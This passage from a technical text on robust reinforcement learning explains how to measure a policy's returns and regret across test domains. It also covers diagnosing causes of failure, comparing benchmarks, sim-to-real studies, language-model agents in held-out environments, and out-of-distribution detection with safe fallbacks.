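The basic result is the policy's return in each test domain, plotted across the range of domains. The average, the tail average, the worst case and the largest regret summarize this result, and each should be reported with the number of domains and episodes used to compute it.

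The lowest measured return partly reflects bad luck. If 100 domains all have a true return of 7 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5, the lowest estimate will be about 5.7. The designer should therefore retest the policy on the worst few domains with fresh episodes before reporting its returns there.

Measuring regret in a domain requires a specialist, a policy trained only in that domain. The specialist may be badly trained, so regret should be measured against the highest return that any known policy achieves there. Training hundreds of specialists may take too long, but the designer can train them only for the worst domains and a random sample of the others.

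Results also vary between training runs. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated two-legged robot carrying a load equal to 80% of its own weight. One adaptive method averaged a 70% success rate over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. A company that deploys one network needs to know about that spread, but researchers leave it out when they report only their best run, as Hamed and colleagues did in their transfer tests.

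A results table needs a separate column for how often each policy stays within safety limits. When Chen and colleagues had a robot arm open a drawer in the RobustRLlib tests, two policies both reached about 99.6% of full performance, but one stayed within its limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

### Telling the causes apart

A remedy that doesn't match the cause of a failure can make it worse. Widening the training range helps a policy that was not trained in strong wind, but it may hurt one that is already too cautious. The measurements below distinguish the main causes of failure.

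| Cause | Measurement that singles it out | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible domain | A specialist also fails, even if its training starts from a policy that works in a similar domain | Remove the domain from the family, or change the hardware or task |
| Missing coverage | A specialist succeeds, training rarely visited the region, and adding such domains removes the failure | Widen the range or sample the region more often |
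| Excess caution | Regret is highest in easy domains, and falls there after training on a narrower range or for the average | Shrink the family, or replace the worst-case objective with a tail average or regret |
| Failure to infer the domain | Retraining with the domain parameter as an input closes most of the gap | Add memory, a sensor, or practice at gathering evidence |
| Poor optimization | Returns are low even in common training domains, and longer training or another algorithm raises them | Train longer, adjust the settings or change the algorithm |
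| Proxy goal | The policy competently pursues the wrong goal in domains that separate the two goals | Add such domains to training and check the reward there |

A failure can have several causes at once. A specialist's failure doesn't prove that a domain is infeasible, but a planner that knows the exact dynamics can provide another check. The test for a proxy goal also requires a guess about what the policy might be pursuing, such as the empty corner in the mouse's maze.

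### A diagnosis with the drone

Suppose the company wants a high average over three equally likely winds. As before, its drone can measure the wind before take-off at a penalty of 0.5. In tests, the trained drone never measures and always takes the long route.

| Policy | Calm | Moderate | Strong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for each wind | 10 | 8 | 5 | 7.67 |
| Measure, then choose | 9.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 7.17 |
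| Short route, the best fixed route | 10 | 8 | 2 | 6.67 |
| Trained drone | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.67 |

The specialists show that the drone could do better in calm and moderate wind, so these domains are feasible. Calm air appears in a third of the training episodes, so coverage isn't the problem. A version that receives the wind as an input matches the specialists, which suggests that the algorithm can learn the routes. The drone still delivers when the company moves the address away from the ridge, so it hasn't merely learned to follow the ridge.

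The trained drone's average is 2 below the specialists'. Of this gap, 0.5 is the loss from measuring, which is unavoidable here. Another 0.5 is the difference between measuring and always taking the short route. The remaining 1 can't come from failing to infer the wind, because always taking the short route doesn't require knowing the wind.

That part arises because the designer trained the drone for the worst case, where the long route's 5 beats the 4.5 from measuring. Retraining for the average should recover at least 1. If the new policy takes the short route in every wind, it still hasn't learned to measure. The designer can then force the drone to measure in some training episodes so that it experiences the benefit. If the company had wanted the best worst-case result, the original policy would need no repair.

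### What current benchmarks vary and miss

With public benchmarks, a designer doesn't have to build every disturbance from scratch. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests whether a detector identifies unfamiliar conditions, while the other two benchmarks in the table measure how well a policy performs under them.

| Benchmark | What it varies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| *Robust Gymnasium* | Observations, actions and the environment, in over 60 tasks | Control delays and changes in the meaning of a scene |
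| RobustRLlib | Observations, actions, dynamics, rewards, delays and scenes, including combined disturbances and changes within an episode | The best achievable return in each disturbed domain |
| *OOD-RL-Bench* | Sensor faults, disturbed dynamics and slow drift | How the agent should act after an alarm |

The main RobustRLlib comparison covered 14 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones under 220 disturbances, with five training runs each. The robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points higher under the most severe, and both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew. Some of that fall may come from domains that are harder for any policy, because the scoring scale is fixed for each task rather than for each domain. Comparing the scores with those of specialists in each domain would settle how much.

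An algorithm's stated purpose also did not reliably predict where it would outperform the others. A method designed for corrupted observations did best against disturbed actions too, and domain randomization with SAC, which targets changed dynamics, also did best when actions arrived late. A designer should therefore test several methods on the disturbances expected in use.

### Few training domains, and ice on the road

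Missing coverage is hard to repair if the designer can train in only one domain. Chapman and colleagues propose generating the missing experience from equations. Their method, context sample enhancement, takes a recorded transition and calculates how it would have differed at a nearby parameter value:

$$\bar s'=s'+\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $f$ gives the next state. A similar correction adjusts the reward.

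Suppose the wind pushes a drone by $0.01\theta^2$ metres per step, and the drone trains at $\theta=5$. A linear approximation around $\theta=5$ gives a push of 0.45 metres at $\theta=7$, where the true value is 0.49, and 0.65 metres at $\theta=9$, where it is 0.81. Doubling the distance from the training domain quadruples the error, from 0.04 to 0.16 metres. Chapman and colleagues prove that the error in a fixed policy's expected return is at most proportional to the squared distance if the dynamics and reward are smooth enough.

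The evaluation used ten trained policies per method on each control task. On a pendulum with varying gravity and goals, the proposed method consistently beat ordinary training and sometimes beat randomization over nearby domains, although randomization had access to exact data from those domains. On a running robot that had to reach speeds far from the training speed, ordinary training did best. The proposed method requires known derivatives, deterministic transitions and an observed domain parameter. It could suit a drone with a wind gauge and accurate flight equations, but not one that has to infer the wind.

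Telling a policy its domain can also backfire. Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, trained policies to drive a car around a racetrack with seven patches of ice. A detailed simulator was too slow for training, so they recorded eight hours of driving in it and fitted faster models of the car. They trained the policies in these models and then tested them in the detailed simulator. The table gives the average share of the track completed before the car lost control, over ten runs:

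| Model of the car used in training | Asphalt only | Asphalt and ice, no surface label | Asphalt and ice, with surface label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics with a learned correction | 40.4% | 83.4% | 28.8% |
| Learned entirely from data | 19.0% | 58.7% | 53.5% |

Training on ice helped greatly, but adding labels for whether the policy was on ice reduced the distance. The reduction is large in the first row. In the second row, it is small compared with the variation between runs, but the labelled policy also held its heading much less accurately.

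Gu and colleagues suggest that a labelled policy learns to rely on the fitted model's version of ice, which differs from the detailed simulator's. Without a label, the policy has to respond to sideways motion and turning rate, which remain useful signals when the model is wrong. These policies had no memory, so they reacted to the slip itself and could not build up evidence about the surface. The ten test runs don't show how much the results would change with retraining, and the study didn't use a real car.

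Given this result, a designer diagnosing a policy that takes the domain parameter as an input should first test it in the training simulator, where the parameter matches the dynamics. If the policy does well there but fails elsewhere, the simulator may be the cause.

A second simulator can also change the ranking of policies. On icy turns inside the fitted models, policies trained with the data-only model succeeded in 39.0% of cases, compared with 19.5% for those trained with the physics-based model. On the icy track in the detailed simulator, the physics-based policy went farther. The two tests used different roads, but the reversal is a good reason not to choose a policy based only on results from the simulator used to train it.

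### Language-model agents in held-out environments

For language-model agents, a new domain may have different actions and goals as well as different dynamics. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model. They used reinforcement learning in one text environment at a time and tested the agent in others. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), household chores (ALFWorld) and a science laboratory (SciWorld).

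Training in the shop raised success there from 34.4% to 58.0%, averaged over three runs. Success at household chores fell from 25.8% to 10.8%, while the puzzle score barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.8%. The final scores alone would not have revealed the drop on household chores, so the test plan should also include the starting policy.

The training and test environments are clearly separate in this experiment, apart from anything the model saw in its original training. The separation is weaker elsewhere in the study because all the agents had some earlier practice in the shop, and a second set also learned from examples of the chores and laboratory tasks. The puzzle was the only environment not used in either kind of preparation.

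Adding irrelevant text to the agent's observations during training raised total success in the held-out environments by 6% to 33% in six comparisons, calculated from the published success rates. The paper reports larger gains for three of them. With this change, the agent trained in the shop reached 17.8% on chores, still below its starting score. Liu and colleagues also found that training in the puzzle preserved other abilities better than training on chores did, even though chores look more like laboratory work. They attribute this to the amount of information in each observation and the difficulty of planning, but four environments are too few to establish the cause.

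### When the target may lie outside the family

A designer who can't rule out an unfamiliar target needs a way to detect it and a safe response. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a safety wrapper that detects changes in the dynamics by comparing the agent's observed behaviour with what it learned to expect. For example, if a drone keeps drifting farther than its model predicts, the wind may be outside the family.

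Detection can be simple. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only the average of an episode's readings and a measure of their similarity to the training data. It was on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong alternatives, and it used roughly 1/600 of the computation.

False alarms can still overwhelm an operator. Suppose one flight in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In 100,000 flights, it raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. A detector should also compare each step with the same stage of a normal run. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a learned model's errors usually grow late in an episode even when nothing is wrong.

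After an alarm, the agent can hand over to a simpler controller. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does this for electricity networks. It compares the learned policy with a reference policy on held-out data and marks the states where the learned policy does worse as critical. It then sets the uncertainty threshold so that only a chosen fraction of the critical states falls below it. With 200 critical states and a permitted fraction of 5%, the fallback takes over in 190. The threshold doesn't limit false alarms, or missed critical states in a kind of domain absent from the held-out data. The fallback must also work in the unfamiliar domain. For example, a drone that responds to a storm by flying home needs enough power to get there.

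If some target data becomes available, the designer can use it to decide whether the training range is wide enough. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, do this with an ensemble of critics, networks that each estimate the policy's future return:

1. Train the policy on simulated data from the current range, and train the critics to predict accurately there but to disagree on data from a slightly wider range.
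2. Measure their disagreement on recorded data from the target.
3. If it exceeds a threshold based on familiar runs, add the wider data to training, widen the range again and repeat. Otherwise, deploy the policy.

The target data for a real four-legged robot came from ten runs with a safe default policy. When training varied the added mass between −1 and 1 kg, the critics' disagreement was above the threshold. It fell below the threshold after the researchers widened the range to −3 to 3 kg and trained for another 1,000 steps. They widened the friction range in the same way. The robot then completed 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and smooth flooring without failure, and carried a 3 kg load. The final mass range was narrower than the simulator's default of −5 to 5 kg, which should reduce unnecessary caution.

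The 3 kg load lies at the edge of the final range, so this success doesn't show that the policy can handle loads outside it. The method widens the range of only one parameter at a time, so it could miss a dangerous combination. The critics can all be wrong in the same way, so low disagreement doesn't prove that the policy is safe. Danesh and colleagues state a theorem that any parameter outside the range changes the correct values by at least a proportional amount, but a parameter with no effect on the robot would be a counterexample.

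With more target data, the designer can adapt the policy instead of widening the range. In the two-legged robot study, Dai and colleagues first trained a policy and a model of the dynamics in simulation. They then ran 20 different versions of the policy in the target, collected about 30 minutes of data and used it to update the model. Finally, they retrained the policy inside the updated model, with a penalty for actions whose results the model couldn't predict confidently. The table gives success rates in a second simulator, averaged over three training runs:

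| Method | 15 kg load | Slippery ground |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomization | 0% | 0% |
| Wide randomization with inference from recent sensor readings | 70% | 95% |
| Simulator refitted to target data | 96% | 0% |
| Learned model adapted to target data | 97% | 99% |

The narrow range included loads up to 3 kg and friction down to 0.4, so both targets lay outside it. The wide range contained both, but the robot trained on it learned to walk on its knees, which the researchers counted as failure. By the tests in the diagnostic table, this looks like excess caution rather than missing coverage, and much of the caution disappeared when the policy could infer the domain. The refitted simulator handled the load almost as well as the learned model, but it estimated the friction at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25.

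On the real robot, the original policy failed every trial. The adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oiled ground. A policy that succeeds 55% of the time would still succeed in all five trials about one time in 20, so the true success rate is uncertain. The researchers didn't report real-robot trials of the other methods.

Collecting the data may be the hardest part. The original policy failed on both targets, and the 20 versions used to collect the data came from the same training. A walking robot may survive repeated falls, but a drone may not survive crashing into water. The drone's designer would need a safe controller to collect the data, as Danesh and colleagues had, or a test site where a crash does little harm.
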